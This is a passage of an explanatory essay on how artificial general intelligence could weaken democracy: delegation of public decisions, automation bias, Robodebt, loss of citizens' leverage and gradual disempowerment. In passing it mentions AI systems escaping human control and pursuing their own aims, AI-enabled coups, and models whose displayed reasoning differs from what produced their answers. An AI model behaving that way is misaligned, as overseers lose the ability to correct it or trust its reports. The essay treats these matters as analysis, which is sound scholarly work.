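# How artificial general intelligence could threaten democratic institutions, and how to prepare governance in advance

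## What AGI is, and what democratic institutions do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs most human cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Some executives say such a system already exists, but many researchers disagree. Democratic institutions are the elections, legislatures, courts, accountable agencies, free press and voluntary associations through which citizens control their government.

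Those institutions developed when governing required many people. Clerks processed claims, police enforced laws, and soldiers followed orders or refused them. A machine able to do most of that work would change who does the work of governing and what rulers need from the people they rule. Scholars and policy researchers have begun to ask how this could weaken democracy, and whether the rules governments now write for sub-AGI systems (all AI systems below the standard above) prepare anyone for it.

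### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ mainly on which people the machine must match and on how many tasks. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) describe a nonbiological system that can perform any cognitive function humans now perform, at least as well as the median human. They admit that the measure is crude. It requires only median performance but across every cognitive function, so a system that outperformed every chemist but could not follow an ordinary social situation would not qualify.

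In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, grade systems separately by performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). A general system earns a level when it meets that level's performance standard on most cognitive tasks, so it may fall short on some.

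| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow system that Morris and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
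| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Morris and colleagues measure systems against "skilled adults", not all adults. They compare a system's English prose only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so even their Competent level can be harder to reach than the level of the median human. They think Competent AGI fits most older uses of the term. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which is closer to their Exceptional level. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists, among other definitions, a stricter one that requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

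It matters a good deal for democracy which people an AI system is compared with. Lazar and Pascal reason that a system better than most humans at all cognitive tasks would very likely be better at governing too. But governments select and train the people who run tax agencies or sit as judges, and a system at the median of the whole population would not obviously outperform them. An Expert system would outperform nine in ten of the people who have the relevant skill, which would make the case for giving it the work hard to dismiss. Morris and colleagues expect widespread job displacement at the Expert level.

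Morris and colleagues offer no test for AGI, and they decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme recognises only "narrow" and "general" systems, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. Their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in five steps. A later DeepMind proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. It would compare systems on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the later paper, used "skilled adults" as the standard. Burnell and colleagues also concede that existing tests leave large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a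 system's knowledge of its own thinking), and so cannot yet establish whether a system has reached AGI.

Scores also depend on the software around a model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions.

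*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds that DeepMind's levels of AGI leave the choice of tests, the certification of systems and any later revision tied to DeepMind. A law whose duties began "when AGI arrives" would give a company it is supposed to bind much of the say over when AGI has arrived.

Capability is also distinct from autonomy. Morris and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from AI as a tool to AI as a fully independent agent, and stress that greater capability makes the more independent arrangements possible but doesn't force anyone to choose them. They list concentration of power among the risks of full independence. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) distinguishes task autonomy, the ability to complete a given task without step-by-step instruction or supervision, from role autonomy,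 the ability to fill a whole human job, including deciding what needs doing.

In a benefits office, a system with task autonomy receives a claim, gathers the records and drafts a decision. A system with role autonomy also decides which claimants to investigate and which complaints can wait. The boundary is blurry, but the second system exercises discretion that the public normally expects an official to answer for. Lazar and Cuéllar base their whole analysis on agents with competent to expert skill, substantial task autonomy and little role autonomy, and still find many reasons for concern. Serious effects on democracy may therefore begin before any system meets the stricter definitions of AGI.

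The most capable AI systems of late 2026 have made the dispute over how to define AGI a practical one. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that the three big American frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models) all released new flagships within ten days of that month. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick describes telling one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, to start a business. The model screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, and produced the first issues of a sales-intelligence service. He calls it "almost" AGI by the standard of being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, a standard he says excludes most actual jobs. The same month, an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had completed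 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, with Claude's help. The proof remains unconfirmed until other mathematicians have checked it, but Elon Musk took it as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that machines still lack the full driving ability most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted. Most of these people could agree on what the systems can do and still disagree on whether to call them AGI, because a definition that requires every cognitive function excludes such uneven systems, while one that requires only most tasks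 may include them. Other claims are too vague to compare with any definition, such as those of OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive, who declared in September that AGI had arrived but, as the AGI Society noted, gave neither a definition nor a test.

### What democratic institutions are for

Elections let citizens choose their rulers and, more importantly, remove them without violence. Between elections, legislatures, auditors, courts and journalists make officials explain what they have done and bear the consequences. Courts and rights protect liberties, including the liberty to organise against the current government. Constitutions divide power among bodies that can block one another, so that taking over one of them is not enough to control the state.

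Political scientists build their measures of democracy from much the same list. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, distinguishes electoral democracy from liberal democracy. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy Report 2026* that electoral democracy requires free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, freedom for parties to form and compete, and a reasonably level field in speech, media and civil society. Elected officials must also hold power in practice. A country could hold faultless elections and still fall short if generals or a machine made the real decisions. Liberal democracy adds effective checks on the executive by the legislature and courts, and a rule of law that secures equal civil liberties.

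The parts of a democracy can fail separately. In V-Dem's data for the United States, the score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in 2025, while the electoral scores held steady. Nord and colleagues no longer class the country as a liberal democracy. Worldwide, they find that over the past decade freedom of expression has declined in 44 countries and the quality of elections has declined in 22. Governments that weaken democracy usually target the press first.

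AGI would arrive when these institutions are already in poor condition. At the end of 2025, by V-Dem's count, 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies and 26% in democracies, including only 7% in liberal democracies. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 twenty years earlier, and 18 were becoming more democratic, down from 27. Much of this shift is democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by people who hold office.

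These figures rest on expert judgement, and the population shares can change greatly with the classification of one large country near a threshold, such as India, which has well over a billion people and which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy. V-Dem's best estimate is 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but measurement error alone could put the number of democracies anywhere between 74 and 95. The average level of democracy has fallen back to that of 1978 if countries are weighted by population, or that of 1995 if they count equally, and it is falling on both measures.

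An institution can also survive while the values it serves decay. Lazar and Cuéllar care about citizens' participation in public decisions, directly or through representatives, and about the freedoms that make self-rule possible. They reject the view of some political scientists that a technology harms democracy only if it helps turn a democracy into something else, and that everything else is a dispute within democracy as long as parties compete and losers leave office. In one of their examples, international banks dictate an elected government's fiscal policy, leaving its voters very little to decide. They add that many existing institutions serve democratic values badly, so keeping every institution as it is would be a poor measure of success.

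Looking only at values is too vague a test, because a critic can describe almost any social change as a loss of self-rule. Courts and regulators need something definite to act on, such as a cancelled election, which anyone can see. AGI could damage either institutions or values, and the two kinds of damage would look quite different. A seizure of power would visibly break institutions. If officials instead approved whatever a machine recommended, every institution would remain in place, and V-Dem's experts might take years to notice the damage.

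### Deepfakes and rogue AI

Much of the public worry about AI and democracy is about whether deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) can swing an election. Lazar and Cuéllar give reasons to look beyond single elections. Isolating the effect of any one factor on the result is extremely hard in a large democracy, and changing people's votes is harder than the makers of campaign technology suggest. Elections also correct themselves to some extent, because a tool that gives one side an unfair advantage will be available to the other side by the next election. Writing in 2025, they judged that synthetic content had so far been more or less irrelevant to the fate of democracies, which faced so many other threats.

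That self-correction works only if the losers get another election and have access to the same tools. A government or company that controlled the most capable systems could deny them the tools, and perhaps the election too. Lasting control over what people see and hear is therefore a larger problem than a forged video in the last week of a campaign.

People also often treat AI systems that escape human control and take power for themselves as part of this subject. Lazar and Pascal distinguish that scenario from their own, which they call "an absent-minded walk down a political primrose path", in which people keep handing decisions to machines because the machines are good at them. Their scenario doesn't require any machine to disobey. An AGI that did exactly what its owner asked could still give the owner enormous power. The two dangers are connected, though, because a government that had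 already handed its agencies over to AI systems would have few people left to notice or resist if those systems began to pursue aims of their own.

### Five mechanisms, and the question of preparation

AGI could threaten democratic institutions in five ways. Officials may delegate making, applying or prioritising public decisions to AI systems, until elected people preside over choices they no longer make. Citizens may lose the leverage they have because rulers need their work, taxes, military service or obedience. Surveillance may become cheap enough for a state to watch everyone instead of choosing whom to watch. A small group may carry out an AI-enabled coup, seizing power illegitimately by using AI in place of the human supporters who could have refused to take part. Whoever controls the systems people use to inform themselves and speak to government may influence both what the public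 believes and what officials hear.

These mechanisms can reinforce one another, but each has its own causal steps and weak points, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. A safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another. For example, strict rules on automated benefit decisions would not stop a coup.

Some argue that governments can prepare before AGI exists by governing today's weaker AI systems. This, they say, builds institutional capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, information, legal powers and working relationships that a government needs to act competently and cannot improvise in an emergency. Some critics say that such preparation comes too early, given how widely forecasts of AGI's arrival differ, and may fix the wrong rules in place. Others say that it treats symptoms and does not address the decision by a few companies to pursue AGI without asking the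 public.

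## Handing public decisions to machines

Delegating public decisions to AI systems is an unusual threat to democracy because it can do harm even if nobody intends it and every official involved is trying to do the job well.

### From doing tasks to setting priorities

Lazar and Pascal argue that if AGI outperforms people at designing, implementing and enforcing rules, everyone who runs an institution will have a reason to use it, from school heads to the agencies responsible for criminal justice and elections. Once it does its assigned tasks much better than people could, officials will want it to find and choose tasks too, and then to set priorities, especially if new problems arrive faster than people can think about them. Eventually the system will have blanket authority to decide and act. Parliament could still pass a law to take that authority back, but it will have stopped using such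 powers.

A city that inspects rented housing could hand decisions to an AI system in stages. At first the system reads the inspectors' photographs and drafts violation notices. Then it chooses which buildings to inspect, because it finds more dangerous wiring with its predictions than the inspectors did with their hunches. Later the mayor's office asks it to divide a budget between housing inspections, food hygiene and road repair, and the council approves the result every year.

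Extending the case for machines from drafting notices to choosing buildings needs little extra argument, because people can check the results of both tasks. But "better than humans" has no clear meaning for dividing the budget, since no measurement settles how many pothole repairs are worth as much as preventing one case of food poisoning. To extend their argument to budgets, Lazar and Pascal need the public either to believe that such trade-offs have a correct answer that machines can find, or to be so short of time that people stop insisting on their own answer. They rely mostly on the shortage of time, which is plausible for a wave of cyberattacks but much less so for a city budget. Machines can also end up setting priorities through the tasks they are given. A system instructed to find as many violations per inspector as possible will send inspectors to crowded blocks and neglect remote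 houses, even though nobody voted for that priority.

Some philosophers would reject an earlier step in the argument, the inference from superior knowledge to a right to rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites David Estlund, who named this inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know best what a patient should eat and still have no right to impose that diet. The objection doesn't weaken the argument as a forecast, though. Lazar and Pascal predict that people will hand power over, and they think it would be a mistake. Their prediction only requires enough officials and voters to commit the fallacy, and they point to the deference people already show to much weaker computer systems.

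Officials may also be slower to act on a system's warnings than the argument supposes. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field evaluation of a system for detecting tax fraud. The system identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

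### Decisions, agencies and feedback

Bullock and colleagues examine what a handover would look like inside a government, which Lazar and Pascal say little about. They assume a system that performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and trace its effects on individual decisions by officials, the structure of agencies, and the feedback from citizens to government. They expect both real gains and dangers at each level.

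Some scholars would let weaker AI systems decide alone only where the decision is clear, repeatable and fairly simple. AGI would remove the reason for that limit. In one imagined scenario, several AI agents share a policy analyst's work: one reads the licensing rules, another checks the case law, and another contacts outside parties for data. A human administrator then approves or rejects the combined result. Most government tasks would go to such "artificial bureaucrats" by default.

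Letting more capable AI make public decisions could make government fairer as well as faster. The US tax service automatically opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for rule-based software. Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of these audits. A more capable system could ignore trivial discrepancies and make sense of rich people's complicated returns.

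Accountability would be harder because a government can't punish an AI system as it can punish an official. If many agencies build on the same model, one flaw can also produce the same bad decision in all of them, whereas human officials would have made different mistakes.

AGI would also change how agencies are organised. Much of the public meets the state through police officers, caseworkers and inspectors who use their own judgement. Scholars call an agency with few or no such staff a "system-level" bureaucracy. Software handles its cases, and the remaining discretion moves to the people who design the software. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to make this form much more common. An agency might become one large AI system that copies itself as demand rises, or it might keep its hierarchy and fill the posts with AI agents. Either could treat similar cases more consistently than people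 do. But unless someone deliberately builds in ways for others to contribute, very few people end up in control, which Bullock and colleagues regard as incompatible with a free society. Such an agency would also have hardly anyone left who could refuse an unlawful order, a safeguard that matters most during a coup.

Researchers have proposed "digital twins", AI models of individual voters that could state their preferences or even vote for them. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people could reasonably let a twin stand in for them when they lacked time or knowledge, if it represented them accurately in 99% of cases. An AGI could also draft proposals, rank them and put them to the twins, and Bullock and colleagues ask whether this would make elected representatives obsolete. They worry about manipulation, accuracy and the loss of dignity in leaving one's part in politics to a proxy.

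Even if 99% of digital twins vote correctly, the other 1% could shift the margin by two points if they all err in the same direction, which is enough to decide many elections. If machines also rank the proposals, supply the feedback and carry out the result, public decisions could run from start to finish without a person taking part. Nothing close to this exists. In one study that Bullock and colleagues discuss, the twins consist of little more than a short list of demographic traits and stated preferences.

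### Why oversight weakens with use

Governments usually answer such worries by promising to keep a human in charge. Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is hard to do in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator watches.

Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a computer do the job becomes less able to do it. Yet the operator has to take over just when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, but then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the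 job well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could happen at a benefits agency. Caseworkers who have decided claims for twenty years will probably be good at reviewing an AI system's decisions. Their successors, who will have only reviewed decisions and never made them, may not recognize a wrong one.

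Lazar and Pascal conclude that automating a task and then relying on people for oversight at critical moments is "a doomed project". Bainbridge was less pessimistic. She suggested some hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, automatic alarms, and computers that work by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Offices also allow more time for oversight than industrial plants do, since a reviewer can put a file aside until the next day, while a plant operator may have only seconds to react.

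People checking a machine's recommendations may accept them despite contrary evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

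The suggestions did not come from a working product, and few agencies would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. But rarer errors might be harder to catch if Bainbridge was right about attention. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed the professionals' accuracy below their unaided level. People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

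Other experiments point the opposite way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The 9.0% is 143 of 1,592 trials, including those where the advice was correct, whereas the mammogram figures count only cases with a wrong suggestion, so the two can't be compared directly. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help were statistically almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. The doctors had evidently not just copied the chatbot's assessments, though the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious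 error.

*‘Just like I thought’*, a Dutch experiment that may be the most useful one for public administration, tested police officers with a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers followed recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement and did not trust the system blindly. This is reassuring where their judgement is sound, but where officers and the system share a prejudice, the officers reviewing its recommendations would miss the error and give it official approval.

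### A hundred thousand decisions a day

Review can fail when there are too many decisions to check, even if reviewers stay alert. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that appeals, audits and judicial review suit caseworkers who handle hundreds of decisions, while an AI system can process millions.

Suppose an agency's AI system makes 100,000 decisions a day. The agency employs 200 reviewers, who each check 36 cases a day, or about one every 13 minutes over eight hours. Together they review 7,200 cases, or 7.2% of the total. If 1% of all decisions are wrong, the system makes 1,000 errors a day, and a random 7.2% of cases will contain about 72 of them. If reviewers notice half of those, they catch 36. The other 964 errors stand unless the people affected complain.

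Even if the reviewers noticed every error in the cases they saw, they would catch 72 errors and miss 928. Better training cannot fix this, because the reviewers never see most of the cases. The agency could use a second AI system to check the first, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that at some point a person has to understand and trust the checking system, which brings the bottleneck back. They also warn that the reasoning an AI model displays may not be the reasoning that produced its answer, so a reviewer who relies on the explanation may be checking the wrong thing.

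The errors may be easier to correct if they share a cause. If thirty-six wrong decisions a day had the same flaw, anyone who compared them would soon find it, and the agency could then correct every affected case, including those nobody had reviewed. But somebody has to look for the pattern and have the power to stop the system. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people found the pattern, but the government continued the scheme for years.

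### Robodebt

The Australian government piloted a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, popularly known as Robodebt, in 2015 and extended it across the country in 2016. It used no AI in the modern sense. Software compared tax office records of recipients' annual income with the income they had reported each fortnight. Where the two differed and the recipient did not supply better records, the software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

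The law, however, based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost the job would average A$1,000 across the year's 26 fortnights, and so would seem to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. Staff had previously looked into such mismatches, but recipients now had to disprove them, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

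A Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The government was slow to correct the mistake. Its lawyers had advised in 2014, before the pilot, that averaging income in this way had no basis in existing law. In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals began to reject debts calculated by the method. An appeal would have tested the method in open court, but the department did not bring one and kept sending notices. The government conceded a recipient's Federal Court case only in November 2019, and it announced refunds in May 2020.

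Robodebt supports the delegation argument only in part. Taking caseworkers out of the process removed the people most likely to spot the mistake and left the checking to recipients, who were least able to do it. But ministers, not the software, made savings the priority, and senior officials kept the scheme going despite the warnings. The formula was also simple enough to check on paper. An AGI's errors could be much harder to find, though a system that knew benefits law well might also have flagged the averaging on the first day. The tribunal members' independent view of the law mattered too. If they had relied on the same AI system as the department, they might never have given the 2017 warnings.

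### Governments and AI agents since 2025

Governments already use a great deal of AI, though mostly to inform decisions. By 2023 the US government had listed more than 1,000 uses, from crop forecasts and translation to fraud detection. Bullock and colleagues found that most of these produced data, condensed it or advised officials. The list included no agents that carry out varied and complex tasks on their own.

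Some governments have since given AI more prominent roles. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI assistant called Diella the minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. The decree left Rama responsible for how the system worked. In June 2025 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, announced a pilot in six states, due to start in January 2026. Under the pilot, private companies use AI to help review whether certain treatments qualify for payment, but a clinician must make the final decision to refuse.

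The Medicare pilot is closer to what Lazar and Pascal fear than Albania's case is, although Albania made the bolder claim and a person signs every Medicare refusal. The companies' pay depends partly on how much spending they prevent, so their contract makes reducing spending a priority, and the clinicians who review individual cases have no say in that.

A government that buys AI software can also adopt its developer's priorities. AI companies set out how a model should behave and which values it should follow in a document called a "constitution" or model specification. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a government which buys the model imports those values as defaults, and that the defaults matter most in agencies without the skill or mandate to change them. This can happen even when the model works as its developer intended. Agencies can adjust a model through instructions and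 further training, or run one whose parameters anyone may download, but someone must still decide whose values the model should follow.

### The case for delegating

Democracies already hand important decisions to unelected officials. Central banks set interest rates, constitutional courts strike down laws, and regulators license medicines. Rost notes that this works because legislatures and voters can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. Few members of parliament could follow a central bank's forecasting model, but they can all read the inflation figures. Rost also draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. An AI system that paid claims correctly and quickly, and kept a record people could check, might pass that test.

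Rost thinks the comparison fails for a superintelligence, which would understand its overseers far better than they understood it. But that argument depends on a radical gap in ability. A system that only matches a good human expert creates no such gap in any single decision, and people might supervise it roughly as they supervise experts now, if they can keep up with the number of decisions.

Better administration can also give voters more of what they voted for. If parliament passes a law and an agency applies it late or unevenly, the election has changed less than it should have. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AGI could carry a legislature's instructions to agencies more reliably and audit the agencies' work in real time. Human officials also don't set a high standard for AGI to meet. As Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede, a caseworker may act on intuition and never record the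 reason. Bullock and colleagues also argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one too weak to provide basic services, so bad administration can endanger liberty too.

These are good reasons to use AGI in government but weaker reasons to depend on it, because they assume that the public can still take the power back. A legislature that loses confidence in its central bankers can appoint other economists, but an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot switch off its AI system without stopping payments. The agency would need to keep enough people in practice to do at least part of the work by hand, and that expense will be hard to defend in a year when nothing has gone wrong. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training their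 operators.

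## When rulers no longer need citizens' work or service

Citizens have leverage over their rulers because they can withhold taxes, labour, military service and everyday obedience. Several writers argue that rulers conceded political rights partly because of this leverage, and that AGI could remove it. Citizens could lose this leverage even if human officials still made every decision.

### Why elites extended the vote

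During the nineteenth century, Western elites gave the vote to poorer people, who were likely to use it to tax the elites. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elites did this because they feared revolution and nobody would have believed a promise of future payments.

In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. The poor can revolt and seize the country's capital, but a revolt destroys some of it. In ordinary years it would destroy so much that nobody tries. In a crisis, such as a lost war or a slump, revolt becomes worthwhile. The elite can then tax itself and pay the poor, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the crisis ends. Giving the poor the vote is a more lasting concession, because the majority then sets the taxes.

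Suppose redistribution is worth 10 a year to a poor person, who values each year's money at nine-tenths of the previous year's. The vote secures this redistribution every year, which is worth 100 in total. If the threat of revolt will recur in only one year in ten, the elite's promise is worth 19, with 10 coming now and 9 from all the payments she can expect later. If the threat will recur in nine years out of ten, the promise is worth 91. In symbols, the vote is worth G/(1 − β) and the promise G + βqG/(1 − β), where G is the yearly gain, β the discount factor and q the chance that a later year brings a threat.

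A constant threat of revolt can make democracy less likely, because it makes the elite's promises to redistribute wealth believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had the largest workers' movement in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but no real democracy until 1919.

The British record fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The resulting act of 1832 still left about 23 million people without a vote. Riots broke out in Hyde Park in 1866, and the next year's act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider other explanations. Enlightenment ideas had circulated for decades before most of the reforms, so they cannot easily explain the timing. The Conservatives who passed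 the 1867 act lost the next election, which is evidence against the idea that they passed it to win votes. But Acemoglu and Robinson concede that the American evidence is more mixed, and they attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changed values.

Their theory explains why rulers gave power away, but not when they would take it back. The model assumes they never do, because excluding people is hard once they have formed parties. Anyone who applies the theory to AGI in an existing democracy has to argue that excluding people would become easier.

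### A ruler's arithmetic

The argument about AI also concerns work and compliance more than revolution. Suppose, as an invented example, that an economy produces 100 and its ruler would gain 20 by excluding citizens from power. If the citizens respond by striking, evading taxes and ignoring orders, the ruler loses half of the output that depends on people. If 80% of output depends on people, the ruler loses 40 (0.5 × 0.8 × 100) and does better to concede. If only 20% does, the loss falls to 10 and the ruler does better to refuse.

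The ruler's best choice changes only when the share falls to 0.4. A country could therefore automate a great deal of work without any loss of rights, and its citizens could wrongly conclude that the danger was imaginary. The result also depends on the assumption that people can withhold half their cooperation. If better surveillance cut that to a fifth, the loss at a share of 0.8 would be 16, and the ruler would refuse even though the economy still ran mostly on human labour.

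People's share of income can also understate how much a ruler depends on their work. If everyone who keeps power stations running stopped work, the damage would far exceed their wages. People could therefore keep a lot of leverage until machines took over the last indispensable jobs. But once only a few of those jobs were left, only the people in them would have that leverage, and a ruler could pay them well and ignore everyone else.

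Growth also complicates this calculation. If AGI raised output to 1,000 while people's share fell to 0.2, their withdrawal would cost 100, more than before automation. That would protect them only if the gain from excluding them stayed near 20, but the gain would probably rise too, because a richer country gives a ruler more to keep.

### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that citizens could lose their influence without any ruler deciding to exclude them. People steer governments and markets explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because those systems cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that in democracies this implicit influence may matter even more than elections, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society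 without it.

Citizens could lose influence over the state through changes in taxes, security and law. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its people. Police and soldiers can refuse an order or let a hated government fall, but automated forces might do neither. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, it may become too complicated for people to use to defend themselves. Yet each company that automates, and each ministry that follows to keep up with foreign rivals, may be acting sensibly.

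Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment. Incomes rise, crime falls and elections continue, but voters have little effect on what happens. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. The milder result is easier to believe because existing incentives only have to continue, while the extreme one also requires governments to do nothing while their citizens go hungry.

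Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states build schools, and companies pay good salaries, partly because productive people earn them money. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of that incentive once AI can do the work. They also argue that customers' preference for humans, often cited as a reason some jobs will survive, would not preserve the incentive. Parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but the state will have lost its economic reason to fund the schools.

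Unlike most writers on the subject, Drago and Laine also propose a measure, the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. This averaged 11.5% across the OECD in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%, and Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold when the corporate tax share in other countries starts to approach these levels. But the share would also rise if voters made their government tax AI companies heavily to support people who had lost their jobs. How governments spend the money would therefore be a better guide.

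In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a more extreme outcome, which he considers improbable but catastrophic. His main addition concerns social ties. A feudal lord was brutal but needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and he lived among them under traditional obligations. The owners of AI and robots might need nobody outside their own circle, and so lose whatever empathy or shared identity holds a democracy together. Carvalho thinks this could happen even if AI were cheap and no company monopolised it.

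He also explains how the tax base could shrink. A family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profit on food and services, paying tax as it does so. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make household robots and farm machines, and live off its own land. There would be no sales or wages to tax. The example assumes very capable robots and a passive government, since the state could still tax the land and the factory.

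Carvalho's point about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, is harder to answer. People who expect these payments to replace wages assume that democratic institutions will survive the concentration of wealth and force its owners to pay. If those institutions depend on citizens' leverage, the payments are least secure when people most need them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. One reason to doubt this assumption is that many people would lose their jobs before they lost their votes, and they would object. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes American dockworkers who went on strike for a total ban on automated cranes and gates.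 They didn't get the ban, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters also won limits on AI after a strike.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries and companies that hold back will lose to those that don't. That is plausible for ports competing for the same cargo, but much less plausible for local services such as schools and courts.

### What oil states show

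No country has had an economy that runs without human labour, so Drago and Laine look at rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or minerals. These states need less from their taxpayers, so if the structural argument is right, they should be less democratic.

In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross reported a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, based on data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. The association was not limited to the Middle East. But comparisons between countries can mislead, because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in far more than oil, and some of those differences could explain both a country's reliance on oil and its form of government.

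In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo try to avoid this problem by following each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They use country fixed effects, which remove all lasting differences between countries, so the estimate depends on what happens in a country as its own resource income changes. They found no systematic tendency for oil or minerals to produce authoritarian rule.

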